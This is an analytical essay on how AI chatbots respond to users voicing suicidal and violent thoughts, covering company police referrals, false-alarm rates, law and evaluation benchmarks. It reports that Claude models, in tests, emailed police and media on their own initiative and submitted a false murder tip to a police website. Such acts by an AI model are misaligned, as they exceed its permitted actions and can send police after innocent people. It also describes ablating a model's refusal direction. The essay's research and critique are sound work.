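In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the share was the same when ChatGPT reached 900 million users, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that both percentages could change materially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement greatly affect estimates of something so rare.

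The post gives no comparable estimate for violent ideation. OpenAI notes that some users show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance, but it didn't count users who voice both suicidal and violent thoughts. If one in 1,000 of the 1.35 million did, there would be 1,350 such cases a week, while OpenAI makes only about 15 police referrals a week for all kinds of violence. On that assumption, ChatGPT's reply would be the only response most of these people got, apart from any from a trusted contact or parent, so its quality matters a great deal.

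OpenAI measured that quality in October 2025 with an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians also compared replies to difficult conversations and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, replies that didn't fully comply with its guides fell by 65%.

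The clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies. If each had called half of the replies undesirable at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A score of 91% therefore shows that GPT-5 mostly followed OpenAI's guides on this test, and even when it did, some qualified clinicians would presumably have preferred a different reply.

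The May 2026 figures are newer and cover both dangers, but OpenAI reported them only as improvements. If "improved by 50%" refers to the share of safe replies, it could describe a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves 70% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe. On that reading, a 52% improvement means the earlier rate was at most 100 ÷ 1.52, or about 66%, because the new rate can't exceed 100%.

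| Test | Danger | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

So before the update, ChatGPT's default model failed at least a third of the tests in which signs of violence towards others built up over several conversations. OpenAI designed these tests to be hard, and the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations, and it deserves credit for testing that weakness. But the current pass rate could be anywhere from very low to nearly perfect.

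OpenAI hasn't released the test conversations, which limits what anyone can conclude from the improvements. Outsiders can't check whether the conversations resemble what real users write, whether the model trained on similar ones, or whether they would agree with OpenAI about which replies were safe. They also can't check whether any contained both despair and violent ideation.

That last point matters because OpenAI reports the two dangers separately. A warm reply that gives the 988 number but ignores "them" might pass a suicide test, and a cold refusal to discuss violence might pass a test on harm to others. Even if a model passed each kind of test 90% of the time on the same combined messages, as few as 80% of its replies might pass both. OpenAI could measure the actual share by scoring every reply to such messages against both standards, and publish the result.

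## Users reported to the police by Anthropic, and the cost of false alarms

OpenAI has published how many referrals it has made to police, but not what happened to the people involved. More is known about a few users whom Anthropic reported in 2026, because journalists obtained police records and spoke to some of the users.

### The Florida arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right away. Just after one o'clock the next morning, she allegedly wrote "This is 100% last chance I'm done" and said she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) takes these messages from a local outlet's account of the arrest report.

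Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that a human review team saw these messages because they were so severe. The team reported them to the police. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested the woman at home without incident, and that the sheriff said she told them she uses AI like a "diary". Court records list a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. She could face up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November, but no plea or verdict appears to be public.

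If the quotations are accurate, Anthropic had good reason to report her. Her messages contained a target, a weapon and a time, all of which the sample message lacks. She hadn't attacked anyone in the 20 hours between the two messages, but a new gun could make an earlier threat more serious.

The messages also contain the words "I'm done", as the sample message does, and "last chance" could mean that she saw violence as a last resort, or she may just have been sick of the chatbot. The published accounts leave out Claude's replies, so we can't tell whether Claude asked if she was thinking of suicide. If she was, the arrest may have kept her from the gun for a while, but a criminal charge doesn't guarantee her any treatment.

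### Threats against Anthropic

One Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which relies on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. A company spokesperson told the Standard that the safeguards process had worked as intended. The user told the newspaper he had been joking. As of 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him, and no later charge appears to be public.

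If he had been serious, he would have had more than three days to reach the office. The delay suggests either that nobody reviewed the message over the weekend or that the reviewers didn't think it was urgent. The reporter Daniel Boguslaw notes in The American Prospect that Anthropic also refused to show the police the messages, citing an internal policy. Withholding a chat normally protects the user, but here it left the police with an accusation and without the words and context that might have shown he was joking.

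The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises the Standard's review of police records. Anthropic reported threats to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of these threats came from Claude conversations or customer support chats. In all five cases, the company gave the police identifying details, such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

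One of the five cases comes close to combining despair with violent ideation. On 29 July, a user wrote that they would bomb the company's headquarters that afternoon, told Claude to call 911, and added "I'm not in crisis". Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. The helpline did no harm, but the user had just denied being suicidal. Claude could also have asked whether the explosives were real and what had made the user so angry. Anthropic reported the threat the next day, although its analyst didn't consider it credible, since no attack had happened and the offices were closed that week.

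In another case, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee found that he had a criminal history involving violence and judged the threat credible. The man later told the Standard that the company "did what it was supposed to do", and he still uses Claude. A person may accept being reported, at least when the consequences for them are minor.

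A report can also lead to police action in another country. On 24 November, a South Korean man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up the headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic passed his message and details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026) reports that officers traced him and went to his flat on 2 December. He said he had sworn at the chatbot as a joke. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) adds that a tactical unit went too, in case of an emergency, and that the police closed the case after finding nothing dangerous.

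In all of these cases except the Florida one, Anthropic was judging threats against itself. It knows its own buildings and staff better than anyone, but it also has a motive to report too readily. Its staff have reason to be afraid. Fortune (2026) reports that in April a man went to OpenAI's headquarters with incendiary devices and kerosene, and allegedly said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed.

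Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks people who concern it over time through a "person-of-interest process". Threat assessors also recommend watching for changes over time. But Boguslaw points out that Anthropic's security staff also monitor protests and activists, and calls the approach "pre-crime". Having an outside reviewer assess threats against the company would reduce the risk that it treats hostile critics as dangerous people.

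### Anthropic's published rules

Under the privacy policy in force since 10 September, Anthropic may share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". In its separate, narrower policy on government requests, Anthropic says it gives the authorities user information only through valid legal process, except in an emergency where immediate disclosure may prevent imminent physical harm or death.

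The two policies could lead to different decisions. A credible plan to attack someone in six months would satisfy the privacy policy but probably not the emergency exception. The bomb threat of 29 July seems to have met neither policy's standard by the time Anthropic reported it, if the company shared the analyst's doubts. Anthropic could say that only the privacy policy applies when it reports someone on its own initiative, because the government-request policy covers requests.

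Brinsa's main complaint is that neither policy explains who decides whether to report a user to the police, how quickly, or by what threshold. That is fair, and OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard is only slightly more informative. A user in Florida or South Korea couldn't have predicted which angry sentence would lead to a police visit.

### How many reports would be wrong?

The reported cases can't show how accurate a company's system is, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar messages it dismissed or how many attackers it missed. An invented example can show which numbers matter. In this one, an assistant has 900 million users, 90 of whom are about to attack someone. A detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

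| Stage | Attackers | Other users | Chance that a person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 90 | About 900 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 81 | About 900,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Reported after review | About 73 | About 9,000 | 1 in 124 |

The last figure comes from dividing the true reports by all reports:

73 ÷ (73 + 9,000) ≈ 0.8%

A user flagged by the detector and reported after review is about 80,000 times as likely to be an attacker as a random user, but more than 99% of the reports are still wrong. The detector and reviewers also miss 17 of the 90 attackers.

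If the detector's false-alarm rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01% and nothing else changed, it would flag about 90,000 harmless users, and the reviewers would report 900 of them along with the same 73 attackers. About one report in 13 would then be correct. This would remove 8,100 false reports without missing any more attackers, but in practice a company that flags fewer harmless people usually also misses more dangerous ones.

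It will be hard to keep the false-alarm rate that low by reading text alone. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), first published by Al Jazeera, that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. He worries that a low threshold would flag novelists working out a murder plot.

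OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in a quarter, far fewer than the 9,000 in this example. Its rates must differ a lot from the assumed ones, and it may be reporting only the clearest threats. That would keep many harmless users from being reported, but we can't tell from the total how many attackers it misses as a result.

Some people wrongly reported as violent may be suicidal. If the 4% rate of serious suicidal thoughts among American adults applied to the 9,000 harmless people in the example, 360 would have had such thoughts in the past year, about five times the number of attackers. The real share is probably higher, since these people's messages sounded desperate enough for a reviewer to report them. A company that reports users for violence therefore sends the police to many suicidal people, even if it never reports anyone for suicide risk alone.

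### What a false alarm costs

The most immediate danger of a false alarm is that police officers sometimes injure or kill the people they visit, as the 988 crisis line acknowledges. A report about violence may make a visit more dangerous than an ordinary welfare check, because officers arrive expecting someone with a gun. About a fifth of the people in The Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States showed signs of mental illness. But the count includes only deaths, so it can't show how likely a visit is to end in one.

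No one is known to have been hurt during the police visits that followed Anthropic's reports. This is only weak evidence that such visits are safe, because there have been few of them and most of the people involved were apparently not in crisis. Nobody has published a study of what happens after AI companies call the police. For such a study, a company would have to ask the police about each visit and publish how many people went to hospital, how often officers found a weapon, and whether anyone was hurt.

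A false alarm can also lead to a criminal charge for words that the writer never meant anyone to read. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that another person may view. The Florida woman's lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine, while the prosecution could answer that Anthropic's staff could read the chat and did. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state must prove that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Someone who thought she was writing a diary may not have considered that anyone would read it.

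Other Florida cases suggest that calling a threat a joke doesn't always prevent a charge. WINK News (2022) covered a young man arrested by the same sheriff's office, who said he was led away in handcuffs and charged with a felony over a joke he texted to a friend. The Okaloosa County Sheriff's Office arrested a teenager on two felony charges for a post about local schools, although investigators didn't consider the threat credible and she didn't appear to have access to weapons. Her post spread online and could frighten families, whereas a private chat frightens nobody until a reviewer reads it. These are individual cases from one strict state, so they can't show how often a referral from an AI company leads to a charge.

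Reporting can also damage trust among people who never write anything violent. When OpenAI described its police referrals in August 2025, Futurism reported public anger, though angry posts don't show that many people changed what they tell a chatbot. Futurism also asked how the company would find a user's exact location, and raised the danger of swatting, in which someone makes a false threat in another person's name to send armed police to that person's home. An attacker would only need access to the victim's account, or an account opened with the victim's details.

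If suicidal users stop confiding in assistants, they may lose the only conversation in which anyone would have suggested a crisis line. The best available evidence comes from other settings. In the 2023 poll about 988, 41% of adults worried that a call might bring law enforcement, and Griffin Edwards found more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after news broke of the US government's mass surveillance. None of these studies followed users of AI assistants, and people may forget a news story about an arrest within a week.

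If even 1% of the roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week stopped confiding in the assistant, it would lose the chance to help 13,500 people, more than the 9,000 false reports in the example. The 1% is a guess, but a company could look for such an effect by comparing how often users disclose suicidal thoughts before and after a well-publicised arrest. The Florida sheriff's warning that users are "never truly anonymous" would be a good test case.

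People planning an attack would also have reason to keep quiet or to switch to a model that runs on their own computer. A detector that caught 90% of attackers in the first year might then catch far fewer in the second.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Failing to report a dangerous user can lead to many deaths, as it may have in Tumbler Ridge. Mother Jones (2026) notes that people who used chatbots to plan violence have carried out only a few attacks, but each one can kill more people than police visits over false alarms probably ever will.

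A report prevents an attack only if the police then do something that works. If each correct report in the example has the same 18% chance of preventing an attack as in the Tumbler Ridge illustration, the 73 reports would prevent about 13 attacks, with almost 700 false reports for each attack prevented. The police would probably do better when an attack is close, and worse when it is months away.

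Whether preventing one attack justifies 700 false reports depends mostly on what happens after each report. If most lead to a phone call from someone trained in crisis work, they do little harm. If they lead to 700 armed raids and dozens of felony charges, some of the people harmed will be suicidal, and others will learn from the news never to mention such thoughts. Companies can't control what the police do, but their reports can quote the user, include signs of despair, and ask for a mental health team where one exists.

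They can also use a lower threshold for less harmful steps, such as having a trained person contact the user, and go straight to the police only for messages like the Florida ones, with a named target and a new gun.

### What the law allows

American law lets companies report emergencies but generally doesn't force them to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that handle the public's electronic communications can give the contents to the government without legal process. A company may disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers suicide as well as violence. If a user seems at risk of both, the company doesn't have to decide which danger is greater before it calls for help.

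The emergency exception fits the Florida case much better than the San Francisco one, where a wait of more than three days is hard to reconcile with "without delay". Anthropic might instead rely on another part of the Act, which allows disclosures needed to protect the provider's own rights or property. The emergency exception covers only disclosures to American authorities, which may be why the report about the South Korean man went through the FBI.

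Congress wrote the Act with services such as email in mind, and it isn't settled whether chats with an AI fall under it. If they don't, a company's privacy policy may be the main limit on what it can tell the police, which is a good reason for the policy to be more specific than Anthropic's.

A law that forced companies to scan every chat would raise a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government, but not searches by a private company acting on its own. If the government requires or strongly encourages a private search, courts may treat the company as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, but upheld them because of the special need for railway safety.

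Government-mandated scanning of chats would be harder to defend, because it would cover hundreds of millions of people whom nobody suspects and much of its purpose would be to give evidence to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to the police without their consent. A chatbot that invites people to talk about their troubles while the government requires their chats to be scanned for crimes would resemble that hospital. Courts could also exclude evidence from an unlawful search, so mandatory scanning might make it harder to convict a real attacker.

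Congress has avoided this problem for child sexual abuse material by requiring companies to report apparent material they know about, while expressly not requiring them to search for it. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for threats, requiring a company to report a serious danger if it has already reviewed the conversation and found one. This would resemble the narrow duty Anat Lior recommends. But if lawmakers also required a minimum level of monitoring, so that companies couldn't avoid the duty by not looking, the Fourth Amendment problem would return. The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forced surveillance is "probably a bridge too far", while accepting that AI may make mass killings easier.

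Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, lets a company disclose a user's information without consent in two relevant situations. If an emergency threatens a person's life, health or security, the company may disclose the information to someone who needs it because of the emergency. It must then tell the user in writing without delay, if the user is alive. A company may also go to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

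So Canadian privacy law probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker if it had judged the danger serious enough. But neither exception creates a duty to report, and several days of violent scenarios might not have given OpenAI reasonable grounds to expect a crime. The duty to inform the user after an emergency disclosure is a good rule that American lawmakers could copy. Users would hear about the report from the company as well as from the police, and they could challenge a mistake.

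### Should the model report by itself?

In the Florida and San Francisco cases, humans decided to call the police. Companies could instead give the assistant a way to contact emergency services directly. The best reason is speed, since Claude received the threat about the AR-15 on a Friday and the police heard about it on Tuesday. The assistant is also the only one who can ask another question while the user is still there.

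According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes emailed the police and the media during the company's tests. It did this when testers placed it in scenarios where its users were involved in serious wrongdoing, gave it the tools to contact outsiders, and told it to take initiative. The tests showed that a model may try to report people, but they did not show that its suspicions about real people would be correct.

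On 18 July 2026, an automated Anthropic test led to a false murder tip in Philadelphia. The test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might know something about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

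The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that checks tips. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic stopped the testing process responsible and turned off internet access for Claude in all internal tests until it could confirm that its safeguards worked.

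This incident is only indirect evidence about reporting users to the police. Nobody had told the model that they wanted to hurt anyone, so it didn't misjudge a threat. It was making up a task for a web page, and may have filled in the form as part of the exercise. A different model with instructions for emergencies might behave much better. But the incident shows that a model can pose as a human witness and send the police false information, and that the company may take months to notice. The spam filter that stopped this tip could also stop a true one.

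The larger problem is scale, because a model that misunderstands one kind of joke will repeat the mistake with every user who tells it, while a human reviewer who misunderstands a joke makes one mistake. In the example above, reporting every flag without human review would send the police about 900,000 false reports instead of 9,000. The police couldn't follow up on that many, so they would probably never read the 81 correct ones. A good model would flag fewer people than the assumed detector, but swatters would also learn which words trigger a report.

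For now, the assistant should pass urgent cases to a person and not contact the police on its own judgement. Its summary should include the user's exact words, any target or weapon, signs of suicidal thoughts, and the user's answers to follow-up questions. The company needs trained staff on duty at all hours, or the delay will remain as long as it was in August. The assistant could more safely place a call when the user asks for one and confirms it, because the user has agreed to the help and can correct what the assistant says.

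## Tests of how models answer, and how the judgement could be trained

An assistant must ask the user the right questions before it can pass a useful summary to a human reviewer. Researchers have begun to test how models respond to people in crisis, mostly suicidal people, and have found that a model can recognise the danger and still answer badly.

### Why models refuse suicidal users

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) investigated why some models answer a person who wants to die with a version of "I can't help with that." They gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit support forum. Each model answered under four conditions: with the post alone, with added labels for what the post expressed, with an added response protocol developed with clinicians, and with both additions. Another model, GPT-5-nano,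 judged whether each reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information about where to find help.

When models were given only the post, two small ones accounted for most of the refusals. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 19%. Most of the others almost never refused, but on the Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64% across models.

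Labels reduced the models' refusals but did not improve their answers. Llama's refusals of Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On these posts, faults increased significantly in four of the eight models and decreased significantly in none. On posts from X, Gemma-3-27B ignored distress less often with the labels, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant support services and inappropriate advice to escalate.

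The clinicians' protocol worked much better. With the protocol and no labels, only 2% to 5% of replies to Reddit posts had a fault, and adding the labels changed little.

Goel and colleagues also looked inside some of the models. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took the average activation for ordinary harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

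d = mean activation (harmful requests) − mean activation (harmless requests)

The result, d, is a "refusal direction". None of these requests mentioned suicide or self-harm, but the direction still helped predict which suicidal posts Phi and Llama would refuse. The researchers then removed it from every activation h:

h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂

Here d̂ is d scaled to a length of 1. The change cut Llama's refusals from 34% to 0.3% in a sample that included every Reddit post it had refused. So the model seems to turn away suicidal people partly through the same mechanism it uses to reject harmful requests. But the share of its replies that were faulty rose from 48% to 72%, and it named the risk of suicide less often.

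These results are limited because most of the models were small, and each model answered a single post rather than a conversation. The judge may also favour replies that follow the protocol, because both the protocol and the list of faults reward acknowledging distress and pointing to real help.

The protocol barely covers violence. Its crisis instructions mention thoughts of harming someone else only once, in brackets, in the advice to call 911. A model could follow all the instructions when answering "I'm done, and I'd like some of them to go with me" and never ask who "them" refers to.

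### Recognition and reply are separate skills

Longer conversations show the same gap between recognising a crisis and handling it. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a model play six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. The characters talked to Replika, three versions of Character.AI and four general assistants, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5.4 judged whether the chatbot recognised the risk, and it counted nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or supplying methods.

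| System | Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Character.AI and Replika | 44–58% | 77–93% |

Claude and Grok recognised the risk about equally often, but Grok's conversations were eight times as likely as Claude's to contain repeated harm. Repeated harm occurred in 65% of Grok's conversations when the user was thinking about suicide and 100% when the user was planning it, while GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23% to 10%.

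Six experts reviewed the scoring definitions, but their review didn't test whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. The user-risk scale also covers only suicide. Three of the six characters showed anger as a warning sign, yet a chatbot would have earned no specific credit for asking whom they were angry with.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, a model with public training data. In chats with the model, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, one at a time. The participants checked each reply for five things clinicians would expect, including empathy and naming the risk.

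Across 829 replies, the model nearly always showed empathy, but it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of them. As the client disclosed more, the model became more likely to name the risk and less likely to invite the client to say more. By the seventh message, it was about a sixth as likely to do so as at the start.

Each message both lengthened the chat and added a risk factor, so Judd and colleagues can't tell which made the model withdraw. Comparing these chats with equally long ones about ordinary troubles would separate the two effects. Either cause would be a problem in a combined case, because the user may not explain who "them" refers to until several messages later.

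Many models also fail to find out how serious the danger is. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) rated chatbots on whether they confirmed that a user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Half of the 90 ratings for this were in the worst category, "High Potential for Harm".

All this is a reason not to train an assistant on labels alone. A model trained on the label "suicidal and violent" can learn to recognise the sample message, but not how to answer it. Goel and colleagues supplied their labels in the prompt and did no training, and their labels for the Reddit posts were themes such as loneliness and self-hate. But a model trained to predict those labels would have no more information than one given them in the prompt. To learn how to reply, a model needs examples of good replies, comparisons between better and worse ones, or at least instructions like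 the clinicians' protocol.

Labels are better suited to training the separate systems that flag conversations. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter from the health company Verily caught about 94% of self-harm messages and 99% of messages about violence towards others in Verily's own dataset. The mental health chatbot Ash, described in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), has a separate classifier that shows a banner with crisis resources whatever the chatbot says. That classifier detects only suicide and self-injury, so it would need a second set of labels for the combined case.

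### Users who seem to be planning violence

Few tests include users who may hurt someone else. The largest is in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, by Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025). They started with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to harm, three in each of six categories, including suicide and homicide. They varied the user's age, gender and income to turn these into 2,160 scenarios. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages, which became more serious in stages. In the homicide scenarios, the user progressed from learning violence to justifying it, using it and finally becoming cruel.

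Four models answered these messages: GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B, and Euryale, a community-made model often used for role-play. GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made the situation better, worse or neither. Among replies that weren't neutral, 55% in the homicide scenarios made the situation worse, compared with 34% in the suicide scenarios. Llama improved the situation in 63% of its replies about suicide but only 24% of those about homicide. At the most extreme homicide stage, GPT-5 improved the situation 92% of the time, while Euryale made it worse 87% of the time.

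In one scenario, a 16-year-old girl writes that she shoved her father, who hit a table and "went quiet". Gemma congratulated her on defending herself, and Llama said only that it couldn't help. GPT-5 asked whether her father was conscious and breathing, told her to call the emergency number, and asked whether she was hurt. When a user expresses both despair and thoughts of violence, an assistant needs to pay the same attention to the user's safety and to the safety of the person they might hurt.

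GPT-5's results may be inflated, because it wrote the messages and a smaller version of it judged the replies. The messages were also fixed in advance, so the user couldn't calm down in response to a good reply or directly answer a good question.

Each scenario also belonged to only one category. In one of the original cases, a man in Florida believed that an AI company had killed the chatbot he loved. He charged at police with a knife, and they shot him dead. The researchers filed the case under homicide, although a person who charges at armed police may also want to die.

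Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) use a better standard for judging replies in *Between Help and Harm*, but they have little data on violence. They tested five models on 2,044 messages, of which 380 expressed suicidal thoughts and only 21 expressed violent ones. Each model answered every message three times. Grok 4 Fast did worst on the violent messages, with two harmful replies out of 63. Even a model with no harmful replies in 63 could have a true rate of almost 6%.

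A reply to violent thoughts gets full marks only if it checks for immediate danger to both the user and others, as the combined case requires. But the instructions allowed only one label per message, and the judge received only the standard for that label. If the sample message was labelled "suicidal ideation", a reply that ignored "them" could still have scored five out of five.

Other tests also keep the two dangers apart or merge their results. Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, wrote 13 prompts about threats to oneself and 12 about threats to others, but didn't report separate scores for the two groups. The developers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) tested attack planning and self-harm in separate scenarios. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a code for chatbots that encourage physical violence, but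 that code excludes advice about self-harm. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a set of posts that clinicians labelled for crises, has no category for a user who intends to hurt someone else.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) comes closest to what is needed. Its expert annotators had separate labels for self-harm risk and harm-to-others risk, and its system compares the risks it detects with clinical criteria before escalating. But none of these tests reports how well a model handles both risks in the same conversation, and nobody else appears to have published one that does.

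### A test for the combined case

A first version could use 200 conversations, 50 each with neither sign, despair only, violent ideation only, and both. Suppose a model treats every combined case as suicide alone and gets everything else right:

| What the user shows | What the model recognises | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | 50 of 50 |
| Despair only | Despair | 50 of 50 |
| Violent ideation only | Violent ideation | 50 of 50 |
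| Both | Despair | 0 of 50 |

This model scores 75% while failing all 50 conversations that matter most. Scoring despair and violence separately and averaging the two raises its score to 87.5%, because it is right about despair in all 200 conversations and about violence in 150. If only one conversation in 100 were a combined case, which is probably still more than in real use, the model would score 99%. The test should therefore always report a separate result for each group, not only an average.

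Fifty conversations are enough to expose a serious weakness but not to show that a model is safe. A model that passes 45 of the 50 combined cases could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Even a model that passes all 50 could fail about 6% of such cases. If ChatGPT had 1,350 combined cases a week, as in the earlier illustration, that rate would mean about 80 failures.

A larger set looks feasible, because researchers already label conversations for several dangers at once. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), 35% of 16,423 unsafe samples belonged to more than one category, though few of these may combine despair with violence.

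Some of the conversations should come in matched pairs that differ in one fact. After the sample message, one user could write "I handed in my key card today" and the other "I've still got my key card." In another pair, "them" could mean colleagues in one version and characters in a screenplay in the other. The model should pass a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. If one version in each pair needs escalation and the other doesn't, a model that escalates everything will get half the conversations right but pass none of the pairs.

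Other pairs should differ in something irrelevant, such as the user's age, to check that the model treats both users alike. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the odds of a helpful reply were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults.

Long conversations should make up at least a quarter of the set. The user might express despair in the third message and mention the colleagues in the fortieth. Equally long conversations about ordinary problems would show whether length alone makes the model withdraw.

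The simulated user should also hold back some facts, such as who "they" are, whether there is a gun in the house, and whether a sister lives nearby. The user reveals each one only when asked about it, so a model that never asks will have to decide without them whether to escalate. Some simulated users should also turn down the crisis line. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) includes a scheme for coding what a chatbot does next, such as whether it tells the user to move away from anything they could use to hurt themselves.

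Each conversation then needs three scores, since a model can do well on one and badly on another:

| Score | What the model should do | A failure on the sample message |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Rate each danger as absent, possible or clear | Rates suicide as possible and violence as absent |
| Reply | Offer support, ask about both dangers, withhold dangerous details, keep the user talking | Gives a hotline number and ends the chat |
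| Escalation | Choose between no step, human review and urgent human review | Takes no step after the user names a colleague and mentions a gun |

An AI judge could do most of the scoring. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In 61 of 1,350 comparisons, it missed a potentially harmful reply that a clinician had identified, and in 53 it was too harsh. But those ratings covered only suicide risk, so threat assessors would need to check a judge's scores on violence before anyone relied on them.

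### Who should write the labels

Even people in the same profession disagree about which replies are good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from AI models using the same instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The disagreement was systematic because each psychiatrist consistently applied a coherent view of good care, so hiring more raters wouldn't remove it.

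Suicide clinicians and threat assessors will probably disagree even more. Suppose an assistant comforts the writer of the sample message but asks nothing about the colleagues. A clinician might give this reply five out of five and a threat assessor one. The average is three, the same score as a reply that both found mediocre. A model trained on the average would not learn that the reply was warm but had a serious gap, which one question could have filled.

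It would be better to ask each group of experts about its own field. Clinicians could label the suicide risk and the quality of the support, and threat assessors could label signs such as a grievance, a target or preparation. Both could check simple facts, such as whether the user has named anyone. People who have been suicidal should also take part, as people with experience of mental illness did in the work by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues.

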